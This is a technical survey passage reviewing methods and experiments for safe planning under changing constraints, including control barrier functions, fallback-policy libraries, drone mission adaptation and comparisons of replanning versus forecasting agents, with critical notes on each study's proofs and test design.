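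*Towards Fast and Safety-Guaranteed Trajectory Planning and Tracking for Time-Varying Systems* (Siriya, Chen and Pu, 2024) covers constraints that can change at any of a finite number of moments and whose future values are unknown. The vehicle replans at every change. Before the mission, a computer solves a pursuit game in which the real vehicle chases a simple imaginary one while the worst possible disturbances push it off course. The solution limits how far apart the two can get. During the mission, the planner only has to find a path for the imaginary vehicle that stays at least that far from every obstacle.

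The real vehicle provably obeys the current constraints whenever the imaginary one keeps to its tightened version of them. The guarantee therefore depends on the planner finding a new path after each update. If a zone opens on top of the vehicle, no path exists and the theorem does not apply. In a simulation, an underwater vehicle in waves reached its goal through a tight space, discovering obstacles with its sensors on the way.

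The proof also assumes that planning takes no time. For planners with a known maximum computing time, Siriya and colleagues suggest starting the new plan from a future moment and following the old plan until then. For a closure, this works only if the old plan stays permitted until the new one starts, so part of the notice period has to be used for computing.

After a rule change, the agent needs a fallback that the new rules allow, but it can be different from the old one. Suppose the drone on the line of cells is in cell 5, its fallback leads to the west pad, and cells 2 and 3 close at the same time. The drone can switch to the east pad. If cells 7 and 8 also close at that moment, it has no route to either pad and is in a dead end, although it has not yet broken a rule.

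At each update, the agent's current state must therefore have a fallback under the new rules. An agent cannot guarantee this on its own, because whether a fallback exists also depends on which rules the authority makes. An agent that keeps a reserve can guarantee a fallback, but only for the changes on its list.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function turns a safety requirement into a limit on what the agent may do at the present moment. It is a function h(x) of the state that is zero or positive in permitted states and negative elsewhere. In every permitted state, the agent must have some control available for which

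dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. For example, let h be the distance to a no-fly zone in metres, and let α(h) = 0.1h, in metres per second. The drone may then approach at up to 10 metres per second when it is 100 metres away, at up to 5 when it is 50 metres away, and not at all at the boundary. If it respects this limit throughout, h never becomes negative. A safety filter takes the control that the planner asks for and changes it as little as possible to satisfy the inequality.

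The requirement that a suitable control exists is hard to meet. A drone flying at 20 metres per second towards a boundary 10 metres away needs 40 metres to stop if it can brake at 5 metres per second squared. Distance alone is therefore not a control barrier function for that drone.

A backup control barrier function takes braking into account. The filter simulates a fixed backup policy, such as braking to a halt, for a set time from the current state. The state is recoverable if the whole simulated path is permitted and ends in a set where the policy can keep the agent safe. The filter allows only controls that keep the agent in recoverable states. The backup policy's control always qualifies, so the filter always has a safe control to return, just as the MPC planner always had the rest of its old plan.

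*OcclusionCBF* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) applies this to robots that may meet moving obstacles hidden behind walls or vehicles. Its filter expands each blind area at the obstacles' top speed and requires the backup path to stay out of it. When new sensor data change the blind areas, the set of recoverable states can change suddenly. The proof therefore assumes that the robot's current state is recoverable after every update, although other states may stop being recoverable.

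In the simulations, robots followed a course among moving obstacles, with 100 random layouts for each combination of robot type and number of obstacles. A robot with limited turning completed the course in 86% of trials with 30 obstacles, and one with limited braking did so in 70% of trials with 50 obstacles. For both robots, the method had the highest success rate at every obstacle density among methods that strictly enforced all their constraints. The other trials ended in a collision or with no permitted control, so the theorem did not cover them. Unlike the theory, the software checks the backup path only at sampled moments.

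When Kim, Park and colleagues used a penalty instead of a strict requirement on where the backup path ends, their robot with limited braking did better among dense obstacles but lost the guarantee. Requiring a provable fallback at every step can stop a robot from taking actions that would have turned out well.

In a hardware test of OcclusionCBF, a second robot approached from behind a wall. A filter that considered only visible obstacles reacted too late, and the robots collided. With OcclusionCBF, the robot steered away from the hidden area before the other one appeared, and reached its goal. This worked because the hidden robot's speed was limited. For no-fly zones, OcclusionCBF would need a similar limit on where and how soon they can open.

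### Several fallback plans

A single backup policy can become useless after a change, even when other safe manoeuvres exist. *Policy Library CBF* (Kim, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives the filter a library of policies, such as braking, swerving left and swerving right. At every step, the filter simulates each policy a few seconds ahead under the current constraints and discards those that fail. For each remaining policy, it works out which controls would satisfy the barrier condition, then chooses the policy that permits the widest range. It changes the planner's control only as much as needed to keep it within that range.

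The library need not contain the ideal manoeuvre, only one close enough to it. If some manoeuvre would clear every obstacle by 2 metres, and the library has one that stays within 1.5 metres of it throughout, then the library's manoeuvre clears every obstacle by at least 0.5 metres. Kim, Okamoto and colleagues prove the general result, which requires a finer library when the safe manoeuvre has a smaller margin.

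This result covers only the few seconds simulated. Proving safety at all later times requires true backup policies, which end in states where the agent can stay, and the assumption that the dynamics and constraints do not change. The library makes the agent more likely to have a fallback after a new rule but does not guarantee one.

Each simulation tested this by starting with backup policies that were valid, then letting new obstacles or changed conditions invalidate them. The table gives the percentage of 100 trials that ended without a failure. In the hospital test, running out of time also counted as a failure.

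| Test | Library, widest range of controls | Library, smallest correction | Best method with one fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot in a hospital corridor | 86 | 1 | 14 |
| Car meeting black ice | 100 | 66 | 86 |
| Quadrotor in a warehouse | 100 | 18 | 32 |
| Quadrotor among moving spheres | 100 | 84 | 99 |

In the hospital test, stretchers filled the corridor and moved faster than the robot, so neither stopping nor retreating worked for long. The robot had to enter a side room. The methods with one fallback could only retreat along their route. The version in the second column had the same library, including the room-entry manoeuvres, but chose whichever policy required the smallest immediate correction. It tended to continue along the corridor until it was too late to turn into a room. The robot therefore needed both several fallbacks and a way of choosing among them that kept other options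 available.

In the warehouse, enlarging the library from four escape directions to 64 cut the failure rate from 8% to zero. But among the moving spheres, one fallback policy worked almost as well as fourteen. In hardware tests, a small rover drove among three walking people for three minutes, and a quadrotor reached 11 waypoints in each of two flights among virtual obstacles. The quadrotor's onboard computer took about 32 milliseconds per update, which is negligible compared with any realistic notice period.

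### When the old and new rules contradict each other

So far, a new rule has replaced an old one at a known moment. Sometimes no state satisfies both rules, so the agent also needs to know what it may do while it switches from the old rule to the new one.

*Assured Mission Adaptation of UAVs* (Zudaire, Nahabedian and Uchitel, 2021) gives the example of a drone patrolling six cells in two columns. Cells 0, 2 and 4 are on the left, from top to bottom, and cells 1, 3 and 5 are on the right. The drone has to keep visiting cells 0 and 4, and the right column is a no-fly zone. Mid-flight, the user changes the mission so that the drone has to keep visiting cells 3 and 5, and the left column becomes the no-fly zone instead.

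A common transition requirement is that the drone must always follow at least one of the two sets of rules. It would have to adopt the new rules before dropping the old ones, so both would apply for a moment. But every cell on the left breaks the new rules and every cell on the right breaks the old ones, so no controller can meet this requirement. Having no transition requirement is also unsatisfactory, because the drone could then drop the old rules and fly anywhere before adopting the new ones.

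Zudaire and colleagues instead restrict what the drone may do in between:

□ ( OldStopped ⇒ ( (At.4 ∨ At.5) W NewStarted ) )

Here □ means "at all times", ∨ means "or" and W means "until". Once the drone has dropped the old rules, it must stay in the bottom two cells until it adopts the new ones. It can fly to cell 4 under the old rules, drop them, cross to cell 5 and adopt the new rules there. Software then searches for a controller that provably meets the requirement. The drone keeps flying during the search, so the controller has to work from any state the old mission might have reached by the time the search ends.

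A larger version of the test used a real quadrotor and 163 cells, each ten metres square. Two areas around local obstacles stayed off limits throughout the transition. The software took 7.4 seconds to produce the new controller. The drone then dropped the old rules while inside the new no-fly zone and adopted the new rules only after leaving it.

The drone complied in that flight because its controller could choose when the new rules started, as long as they started eventually. In another of their examples, a drone carrying two packages is about to collect a third when the user forbids carrying three at once. The controller postpones the new rule until the drone has delivered the first two. An aviation authority that closes airspace, however, sets the starting time itself. The whole transition, including the time to compute it, must then fit within the notice and any grace period, and the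 authority must specify what aircraft may do during the transition.

### Violations added up over many episodes

The proofs so far concern every step and assume that the agent knows the effects of its actions and the current rules. Other results cover agents that must learn both from experience while both keep changing. These results use constrained MDPs, in which a policy must keep an expected total within a limit, and they bound the violation summed over many episodes.

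In *Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs* (Wei, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023), each episode has H steps, and the agent earns a compliance score between 0 and 1 on every step. Its expected score over an episode must be at least ρ. If Wₖ is the expected score in episode k, the total violation over K episodes is

V(K) = Σ (ρ − Wₖ), summed over k = 1 to K

An episode above the limit makes the sum smaller, so good episodes can cancel bad ones. Suppose each flight has 10 steps, a step outside closed airspace scores 1, a step inside scores 0, and the limit ρ is 8. If the drone averages 5 on its first 100 flights, it falls short by 300 points. If it then averages 9 on the next 300 flights, it makes up all 300. The total violation is then zero, whereas adding up only the shortfalls would give 300.

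The algorithm relies on this kind of compensation. It divides the run into frames and keeps a running debt. The debt rises after a frame if the estimated compliance score was below a target slightly stricter than ρ, and falls if the score was above it. The larger the debt, the more weight the agent gives to compliance when it chooses actions. The agent also resets its estimates at the end of each frame. With 100,000 episodes and a total variation of 8, a frame would last 250 episodes.

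Wei and colleagues prove that the total violation is zero if the run is long enough. For 20 states, 4 actions, 10 steps per episode and a policy that always meets the limit with at least a full point to spare, the theorem requires about 4 × 10⁵⁷ episodes. The algorithm may work well much sooner, but the theorem gives no guarantee for any run of realistic length. It also requires knowing the total variation in advance. A version without this requirement has a weaker bound on lost reward, which grows as K^(8/9) instead of K^(4/5).

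The theorem cannot cover a strict ban, because it assumes that in every episode some policy could exceed the threshold ρ by a fixed margin. To forbid every step inside closed airspace in the example, a designer would have to set ρ to 10, the highest possible score, which no policy can exceed. With ρ at 9.5, the assumption can hold, but the drone is then allowed an average of half a step per flight in closed airspace. The summed bound is better suited to rules that limit a total, such as a yearly cap on noise over a neighbourhood.

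## Simulated comparisons of replanning and forecasting agents

Researchers use simulations to measure how much reward agents get on particular problems, which worst-case bounds do not show. To isolate the effect of a forecast, an experiment must compare agents that differ only in the forecast, with the same search depth, replanning frequency and information about the present. Most published comparisons change two or three of these factors at once.

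### FF-Replan and avoidable dead ends

Early evidence favoured replanning without a forecast. FF-Replan, a program by Yoon, Fern and Givan, ignores the probabilities in a problem, plans with a fast ordinary planner, and replans when something unexpected happens. It did well in the 2004 International Planning Competition, and *Planning and Acting with Non-Deterministic Events* (Chrpa, Gemrot and Pilát, 2020) calls it the unofficial winner of the probabilistic track in 2006.

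This approach works as long as the agent can recover from every surprise. Chrpa and colleagues built two test worlds in which a careless agent cannot always recover. In one, an underwater vehicle collects samples while ships pass through the area, and a ship that moves onto the vehicle's cell destroys it. In the other, the agent crosses a grid of platforms to collect resources. Some platforms are solid, but others shrink from large to medium to small and then vanish, killing an agent standing on them. Vanished platforms may later reappear at full size.

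The table gives the range of successes per 100 runs over six problems in each world.

| Agent | Underwater vehicle | Platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Replans when its next action is impossible | 49–98 | 1–24 |
| Replans after every event | 47–93 | 0–15 |
| Retreats when it gets too close to danger | 80–100 | 83–100 |
| Plans from one safe state to the next | 100 | 100 |

On all six platform problems, the agent that replanned after every event succeeded less often than the one that waited until it was stuck. Each new plan still relied on the platforms staying as they were.

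The reserve-keeping agent in the last row replans only in safe states, which no sequence of events can turn into a dead end, and it leaves one only when it is sure to reach another. In the underwater world, this took at most 8% more actions than waiting until stuck. On five of the six platform problems it took 28% to 41% more, although those averages leave out the many runs in which the replanning agent died.

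Such caution can also leave an agent waiting forever. If three shrinking platforms lie in a row, no fixed sequence of steps is certain to get the agent across, so it stays where it is. It could cross safely by stepping onto the first platform, looking at the other two, and stepping back if they were too small. Chrpa and colleagues also tried a planner that works out a response to every possible event. It solved the simplest of the twelve underwater problems in 987 seconds, but none of the others within half an hour.

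None of the agents in the table used probabilities, so the experiment shows that a reserve can be very valuable but does not measure the value of a forecast.

### Planning for the worst change within a bound

Lecarpentier and Rachelson call their worst-case planner RATS (risk-averse tree search). It knows the present transitions p and rewards r exactly, and it assumes that for any two times t and t′

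W₁(pₜ, pₜ′) ≤ Lₚ |t − t′| and |rₜ − rₜ′| ≤ Lᵣ |t − t′|

Conditions of this form are called Lipschitz conditions, and the constants Lₚ and Lᵣ limit the rate of change. W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to turn one probability distribution into another, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. For example, shifting a probability of 0.2 by two cells takes 0.4 units of work.

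To choose an action, RATS builds a tree of possible futures, much as a chess program does. At points where the agent chooses, it takes the action with the highest value. At points where the world responds, it takes the lowest value that the speed limits allow. For a moment k steps ahead, this means reducing the expected reward by (Lₚ + Lᵣ)k and changing the transitions to

p̂ = (1 − λ)p + λp_worst, with λ = min(1, Lₚk / W₁(p, p_worst))

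where p_worst leads with certainty to the worst next state. Suppose a drone's move north always succeeds at present, Lₚ is 0.1, and the worst cell is two cells from where the drone would arrive. Three steps ahead, λ is 0.3/2 = 0.15, so RATS plans as if the move will succeed with probability 0.85 and end in the worst cell with probability 0.15. After each real step it takes a new snapshot and searches again.

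The search takes a lot of computation because, with 20 states and four actions, each extra step of depth can make the tree 80 times larger. Lecarpentier and Rachelson tested RATS on a small grid, where an agent starts between two goals and can fall into holes on the way. Reaching a goal gives a reward of 1, and falling into a hole gives −1. The right-hand goal is nearer, so discounting makes it worth more. At first every move succeeds, but later the agent may slip sideways when it moves left or right, with a probability of up to 0.45 in each direction. They varied which side became slippery.

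The simulations compared RATS with a replanning agent, which found the best policy for the current snapshot at every step, and with an agent that knew in advance how the slipperiness would develop. The replanning agent always started to the right. It earned a high return when only the left side deteriorated and a low one when only the right side did. RATS always started to the left, because the right-hand route would be more dangerous if it became slippery, and its return varied much less. In the worst 5% of runs, RATS earned more on average than either other agent. It could beat even the agent with advance knowledge on this measure because that agent maximized its average return over all runs.

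RATS and the replanning agent both lacked a forecast, so the difference between them comes from RATS's pessimism. Comparing the replanning agent with the agent that had foresight isolates the effect of knowing the future, since both maximize expected return. That foresight was perfect, so the gap between these two agents is the most that any forecast could add. As in the corridor example, a forecast helps only when it changes the agent's choice. When only the left side deteriorates, the gap should be zero, because the replanning agent already takes the nearer route, which stays firm.

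The limit on how fast transition probabilities could change was also loose in this test. With Lₚ = 1 and neighbouring cells one unit apart, RATS could treat a sideways slip two steps ahead as certain, although the true probability never exceeded 0.45 in either direction.

### Two ways to be less pessimistic

*Act as You Learn* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that RATS assumes too much knowledge and is too pessimistic, because an agent rarely has an exact model of the world just after a change and need not expect the worst everywhere once it has gained some experience. The paper's algorithm, ADA-MCTS (adaptive Monte Carlo tree search), is for an agent that is told that something has changed but does not know what.

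The agent learns the new transitions with a Bayesian neural network, which produces many slightly different predictions for each action. If the predictions disagree, the agent has too little data about that part of the world. If they agree that the outcome is highly random, more data will not help. In both cases, the search assumes that the action will lead to the worst state it could reach. Otherwise, it samples outcomes from the learned model. The agent therefore starts cautiously and becomes less cautious in the parts of the world it has learned about.

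This suits a change in the wind better than an announced no-fly zone, which leaves the agent nothing to learn about the present rule.

Another approach reuses what the agent knew before the change. Pettet, Zhang and colleagues, in *Decision Making in Non-Stationary Environments with Policy-Augmented Search*, start from the problem that training a new policy takes too long, while a quick search on an updated model can be inaccurate. Their method, PA-MCTS, scores each action a in state s as

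αQ_old(s, a) + (1 − α)G(s, a)

Q_old is the action's long-run value under the old conditions, and G is the estimate from a new search. If two actions have old values of 8 and 5, and the new search gives them 3 and 6, then with α = 0.25 the scores are 4.25 and 5.75, so the agent takes the second action. With α = 0.75 the scores are 6.75 and 5.25, so the agent takes the first.

The case for mixing the two is that a small change in the world should leave most good actions good. Pettet and colleagues prove that the best long-run value of any action changes by at most γηR/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor, η limits the change in transition probabilities, and R limits the size of any reward. They acknowledge that the bound is loose. In their example, an agent on ice always moved where it intended before the change and does so only a third of the time after it, which makes η about 1.33. With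 γ = 0.9 and R = 1, the bound is about 120, although no two values in such a problem can differ by more than 20.

The theorem also assumes that only the transitions change. When a no-fly zone appears, the old values are still high for the route through it, and with a large α they could outweigh the results of the new search. A designer who used the method for a hard ban would have to remove the forbidden actions before comparing scores.

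### Agents that receive word of a change and agents that do not

Keplinger and colleagues ran all these planners in NS-Gym, their toolkit of changing environments, which has three levels of notification about changes. At the basic level, the agent receives a yes-or-no signal of whether something has changed. At the detailed level, it also receives the size of the change. At the highest level, it receives a model to plan with. This model is an up-to-date snapshot if the experimenter has turned on detailed notification; otherwise it describes the world before any change. No level gives the agent information about future changes.

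The January 2025 preprint compares six algorithms: RATS, ADA-MCTS, PA-MCTS, plain Monte Carlo tree search, AlphaZero and double deep Q-learning. AlphaZero combines tree search with a neural network, which the experimenters trained before any change in the environment. Double deep Q-learning uses a learned policy and no search. The four test problems are the bridge from the RATS experiment, a slippery frozen lake with holes, a walk beside a cliff, and a cart that balances a pole.

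The table gives mean rewards when conditions worsened gradually during each run. Plain tree search with an up-to-date snapshot is the simplest form of the replanning agent.

| Problem | Best with notice | Best without notice | Plain tree search, with notice | Plain tree search, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | AlphaZero, 0.60 | AlphaZero, 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Frozen lake | RATS, 0.71 | RATS, 0.71 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
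| Cliff | AlphaZero, 78 | AlphaZero, 76 | −847 | −908 |
| Cart and pole | PA-MCTS, 1,392 | AlphaZero, 251 | 703 | 149 |

Keplinger and colleagues' results only modestly support their conclusion that notification generally improves performance. They report 27 pairs of scores with and without notice, counting PA-MCTS separately for each of its three values of α. Notice raised the score in 14 pairs, lowered it in 10 and made no difference in 3, and many of the differences are smaller than the reported uncertainty. The large gains came on the cart, where plain tree search scored almost five times as much with notice, and PA-MCTS with α = 0.25 rose from 109 to 1,392. With α at 0.5 or 0.75, PA-MCTS scored no more than 100 even with notice, so the old policy helped only when it had a small weight.

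Two agents can both replan on the current snapshot and still perform very differently. In the cliff task, AlphaZero averaged 78 and plain tree search averaged −847, although both used the same model and neither had a forecast. If a good forecasting planner outperforms a weak replanning planner, the difference could therefore come from better search rather than from the forecast.

In a separate set of tests, conditions changed once, without notice to the agents. Pessimism helped on the frozen lake, where RATS averaged 0.88 and plain tree search 0.25 when the probability of moving in the intended direction fell to 0.6. On the bridge, however, RATS scored lowest of all the planners when that probability fell to 0.4, averaging −0.98 where the lowest possible reward is −1.

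ADA-MCTS was meant to improve on worst-case planning, and Luo and colleagues report that it significantly outperformed the methods they compared it with. In NS-Gym, it beat RATS in only 3 of the 12 comparisons where agents were not notified of changes. One of these wins was on the frozen lake after the largest single change, where ADA-MCTS averaged 0.67 and RATS 0.60, each with a standard error of 0.05. After a smaller change, RATS averaged 0.97 and ADA-MCTS 0.49. Learning a new model takes time, and an agent may reach the goal or fall into a hole before the learning helps.

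The main tables do not separately rank agents that receive only the yes-or-no signal. ADA-MCTS is designed for that situation, but its scores appear among those without notification. The tests also do not isolate the effect of forecasting, because none of the six algorithms has probabilities for future changes. All the changes are to the effects of actions, such as slipping, not to the rules about which places are allowed.

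### Forecasting where a crowd will go

*Orienteering Problem with Uncertain Time-Varying Rewards* includes forecasts. A simulated service robot moves around an indoor space 25 metres square, with 20 pedestrians and 13 gathering spots, and tries to meet as many people as possible in four minutes. It earns one point for each person at a spot when it arrives, and again every five seconds if it stays. It always knows how many people are at each spot, but not where they will go next.

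The pedestrians start at an entrance and join one of two loops with equal probability. At each transition, a pedestrian moves to the next spot in the loop with probability 0.75, skips a spot with probability 0.05 and stays with probability 0.2. Before each test, the robot's planner observes the crowd for four minutes and estimates a matrix P̂ of these probabilities. The forecast for k transitions ahead is rP̂ᵏ, where the row vector r holds the current number of people at each spot.

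For example, if 10 people are at one spot now, the forecast after one transition is 2 people at that spot, 7.5 at the next and 0.5 at the one after. A robot that heads for the first spot and arrives one transition later can expect to meet 2 people there.

The study compared five planners on 100 test cases, with ten arrangements of the spots in each of ten buildings. The gap is how far a planner's reward fell below the oracle's. The oracle planned with the pedestrians' future distributions, taken from recorded movements. The last column covers only the three forecasting planners and shows how often each did best.

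| Planner | Looks ahead | Chooses again at each stop | Forecast | Gap | Best of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | One stop | Yes | None | Largest | – |
| One-step | One stop | Yes | Estimated | 22.5% | 11 |
| Offline | Whole trip | No | Estimated | 8.9% | 25 |
| Adaptive online | Whole trip | Yes | Estimated | 2.1% | 64 |
| Oracle | Whole trip | – | Recorded movements | 0 | – |

The greedy and one-step planners differ only in whether they forecast. Both use the latest counts to choose just the next stop. The greedy planner goes where most people are now, while the one-step planner goes where it expects most people to be when it arrives. The one-step planner earned more, so the forecast helped.

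The offline and adaptive planners have the same forecast and horizon and differ only in replanning, which reduced the gap from 8.9% to 2.1%. The one-step and adaptive planners both use fresh counts and the same forecast, but the adaptive planner looks ahead over the whole trip, which reduced the gap from 22.5% to 2.1%. With this forecast, the longer horizon therefore reduced the gap more than replanning did.

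The experiment did not include a planner that replans over a long horizon without a forecast, as a replanning agent does. Such a planner would treat the present counts as fixed, plan the whole trip, and plan again at the next stop. Without it, the experiment cannot show how much of the adaptive planner's lead over the greedy planner came from the forecast and how much from the longer horizon. This has not been tested, but the missing planner might have done little better than the greedy one, since with fixed counts and repeated collection its best plan would often be to go to a crowded spot and stay there.

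The crowd is also hard for an agent that plans as if current conditions will last, because each pedestrian has an 80% chance of leaving at every transition, whereas a no-fly zone or an open corridor may stay unchanged for the whole flight.

Even in this test, replanning was not always better. In one confined space, the offline planner earned 241 and the adaptive planner 193. In an open space, the adaptive planner earned 194 and the offline planner 135. Across all 100 cases, rewards tended to vary more in spaces with more open floor, and replanning tended to have a larger advantage where rewards varied more, but both correlations were weak (0.36 and 0.29).

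The paper also gives a proof that the adaptive planner is optimal if its estimate P̂ is exact, but the proof does not hold for the planner as defined, which compares fixed routes and ignores the value of deciding later with more information. For example, suppose a crowd of ten is about to move into one of two neighbouring rooms, with equal chances, while a steady crowd of six is in a third room further away, and the robot has time to meet only one crowd. A fixed route to either of the first two rooms has an expected reward of 5, so the planner goes to the third room and earns 6. A planner that allowed for its next observation would wait between the first two rooms, see where the crowd went, and earn 10. The small average gap suggests that such cases were rare or had little effect on reward in these buildings.

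### A search in which replanning gained nothing

*Maximizing Detection Probability in UAV Search Missions using Random-Key Optimizers* (Dantas, Shiguemori and Chaves, 2026) simulates drones looking for disaster victims. A map gives the probability of finding a victim in each cell, and the drones have too little battery to visit every cell. The paper varies whether the planner has this map and whether it replans during the flight. The table gives the percentage of victims found, averaged over ten runs.

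| | With the map | With a uniform map |
|---|---|---|
| Plans once | 58.9 | 48.8 |
| Replans during the flight | 56.0 | 43.7 |

Replanning had no measurable benefit. With the map, the replanning version did better in four runs, worse in five and the same in one, a difference well within chance. Having the map improved results by 10 to 12 percentage points. A simpler planner also had the map and repeatedly picked the most promising next cell for the time it would take. It found 49.5% and did worse than the full replanning planner in all ten runs.

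One reason is that every version had the same total computing time, so the replanning version had to divide it among several shorter searches. When Dantas and colleagues gave each new plan the full amount, four of six replanning schedules found 5 to 7 percentage points more victims than a single plan did.

Another likely reason is that replanning had little new information to use. The victims did not move, and the map changed mainly when a drone searched a cell and found nobody, which reduced the probability there to almost zero. A planner can allow for most of these changes before take-off, because its plan specifies which cells the drone will search. The original plan could not have accounted for a new no-fly zone. The result is therefore only weak evidence against replanning after a rule change, but it is good evidence that replanning with little new information can waste effort.

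The map forecasts where the victims are rather than how the world will change, but its errors are still instructive. In a separate test, drones found 52.5% of victims with an accurate map and 37.6% with a uniform map, which gives no information. Adding large random errors to the accurate map reduced its result to 41.0%, still better than the uniform map. A large systematic bias reduced it to 20.2%, about half the uniform map's result. Random errors tend to leave the best areas standing out, but a consistent bias repeatedly sends the drones to the wrong areas. Closure statistics from the wrong season could mislead a drone in the same way.

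Dantas and colleagues also tested whether a planner should change its goal during the flight, for example by first maximizing the chance of finding victims and later minimizing travel. With one drone, the best changing schedule found 91.6% of victims, compared with 79.5% for the best fixed one. With two drones they tied, and with three the fixed schedule was slightly ahead. The single-drone advantage may be partly luck, because the researchers ran each schedule only once per fleet size. They also tried 32 changing schedules but only nine fixed ones, which gave the changing schedules more chances of an unusually good result.

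### Barriers that move overnight

*When Remembering and Planning Are Worth It* (Madani, Burns and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that walks from home to food every day on a grid with barriers. The agent can see only the neighbouring cells. Each night some barriers disappear and the same number appear elsewhere, and the agent discovers these changes only when it reaches them. The change rate is the proportion of barriers that move each night.

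The main planner records what it sees in each cell and when. It learns how reliable these records are by checking them against what it later finds. If 10% of barriers move every night, a barrier seen yesterday has a probability of about 0.9 of still being there, and one seen two days ago about 0.81. Each time it plans, the planner samples a plausible map using these probabilities, finds a path on it, and replans if it meets an unexpected barrier.

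This agent averaged 80 steps a day over 20 days on a 15-by-15 grid with a change rate of 10%. The shortest possible journeys averaged 15.5 steps. An agent that repeated the last successful path, and explored when that failed, averaged 209. One that could smell the direction of the food but remembered nothing about earlier days averaged 200. With no overnight changes or movement errors, the first agent took 18 steps and the path-repeating agent took 39.

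Madani and colleagues find that a remembered map helps an agent as long as the world does not change too quickly and the agent knows roughly where it is. On larger grids and without movement errors, the map-based agent took less than a thirtieth as many steps as the agent guided by smell. When the map-based agent's movements became unreliable enough, it lost track of its position, its map filled with misplaced barriers, and the agent guided by smell did better. The map-based agent also had to keep updating its memory. Its journeys became longer again when the researchers stopped the updates after day 10.

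The barrier results do not isolate the effect of the learned probabilities, because the agent that took 209 steps had no map, and that alone could explain its disadvantage. The comparison lacks an agent that replans using the last map it saw and assumes every remembered barrier is still in place. With a change rate of 10%, that assumption would be correct for nine in ten of the barriers it saw the day before. This agent might do almost as well, or better, because an agent that draws its map at random will sometimes leave out a barrier that is still there and walk into it.

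Another experiment in the same paper comes closer to isolating the effect of forecasting. The food moved between corners of the grid, and the researchers varied how many days the agent could remember. The table gives the average number of steps over the last 10 of 30 days.

| Days remembered | Two corners in turn | Two corners at random | Four corners in turn | Four corners at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
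| 1 | 178 | 124 | 182 | 179 |
| 2 | 28 | 81 | 192 | 165 |
| 5 | 35 | 59 | 33 | 159 |
| 10 | 30 | 55 | 41 | 129 |

When the food alternates between two corners, it is always where it was two days earlier. An agent with one day of memory cannot discover this and has to search the grid again. With two days of memory, it can predict the food's location, and its journey falls from 178 steps to 28. The extra memory also gives the agent more information about barriers, but that can explain little of the gain, because a second day of memory did not help when the food rotated through four corners. In that case, performance improved only with five days of memory, which included the visit to the same corner four days earlier.

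Forecasting helped much less when the food appeared at random in one of four corners. Five days of memory shortened the journey only from 179 steps to 159, about the same as for the agent guided by smell. The agent knew the four possible places but still had to search them. A danger area that is active every weekday morning resembles the alternating food, and forecasting it could save a drone many wasted flights. Closures for road accidents are closer to the random case, where a forecast can at best show which areas are more likely to close.

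## Simulated tests of how often agents break new rules

An agent can earn a high reward while breaking many rules, so some researchers count violations directly. Because a drone that never takes off breaks no airspace rules, a useful test also measures how much of its task the agent completed.

### Red zones that move at random

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues developed R-HTN partly because people find it hard to replan when constraints change. They cite experiments in which people in charge of several drones often failed to reroute them when airspace unexpectedly became restricted.

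One simulated test compares three types of drone. Compliant drones obey the user and ignore the zones, so they take the shortest route even if it crosses a red zone. Nonadaptive drones stop and wait for a new order if their next step would enter a zone. Adaptive drones look for a way around it.

In each run, five drones of one type start together on a 20-by-20 grid and head for different destinations. Ten red zones of four cells each cover a tenth of the grid. At every step, each zone moves with a fixed probability, which the researchers varied from 0 to 50%. A drone starts with 38 points. It loses 1 point for an ordinary step and 20 for a step into, within or out of a zone, and it stops when its points run out.

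The table gives the range of averages across these probabilities, with 100 runs at each.

| Drone type | At a red zone | Destinations reached, of 5 | Penalty points | Violations per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | Flies through | 2–3 | 140–160 | 4–6 |
| Nonadaptive | Stops | 2–2.5 | Fewest | 0 |
| Adaptive | Goes round | 4–4.5 | About half of Compliant's | 0 |

When the zones moved more often, the Compliant drones reached more destinations and committed fewer violations, because zones sometimes moved out of the drones' way. Moving the zones more often did not close more of the grid.

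The zeros in the last column follow from the design of the test. A zone never appears on top of a drone, and a drone may always stay where it is, so any agent that checks its next step against the current zones would score zero, however often the zones moved. The more informative result is that drones that went around the zones reached almost twice as many destinations as drones that stopped.

The comparison with the Compliant drones depends heavily on the penalty. A drone loses a total of 40 points for one step into a zone and one step out, which is more than it has at the start. A Compliant drone therefore cannot cross a zone and fly on unless the zone moves away while the drone is inside. With a smaller penalty, these drones would reach more destinations while still breaking the rule.

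Adaptive drones missed some destinations because a zone covered them, and others because the drones ran out of points while going around a zone. Their detour rule, which picks the permitted step that ends nearest the destination, may waste points. For example, if the destination is straight ahead, behind the right half of a zone two cells wide, a drone that sidesteps to the left is still in front of the zone, and the rule then picks the step back to the right. The drone could shuttle between the two cells until the zone moves or its points run out. A planner that searched for a whole route would not get stuck this way.

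### Safety margins that depend on traffic

Obeying the same rule can require different behaviour in different conditions. A car must avoid collisions in all traffic, but it needs different gaps in light and heavy traffic. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) presents LILAC+, a safety layer that adjusts such margins. It checks each action a learned driving policy proposes and replaces any that breaks the current margins.

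LILAC+ describes the traffic by its density, the aggressiveness of other drivers and the amount of sensor noise. To predict the next conditions, it counts how often each set of conditions has followed another. It then adjusts the margins in three ways:

- It requires larger gaps when present or predicted traffic is riskier.
- It becomes more cautious when conditions are likely to change faster than the agent can adapt.
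- It spreads a limited safety budget over the remaining steps. If a budget of 10 has to last 100 steps, each step may use up to 0.1, and a forecast of risky traffic lowers that limit.

The main test is a single driving task in which a simulated car merges onto a highway while traffic conditions change sharply. The table gives averages over 30 runs.

| Safety method | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
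| None | 165.10 | 177.56 |
| Fixed constraints | 4.76 | 119.48 |
| LILAC+ | 1.55 | 109.70 |

Fixed constraints removed 97% of the violations. LILAC+ removed two-thirds of the rest but reduced the reward by another 8%. The car stayed further from other vehicles on average under the fixed constraints, so LILAC+ did not prevent these violations simply by keeping more distance.

The test was easier than real driving in one important way, because LILAC+ read the current traffic conditions directly from the simulator and did not have to detect changes itself. The comparison also does not show whether prediction helped, because LILAC+ used both present and predicted conditions. In Tomashevskiy's tests, versions with only some of the three adjustments had more violations than the full version. But all three adjustments use the forecast, so removing one does not isolate the forecast's effect.

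### Caution when change outpaces adaptation

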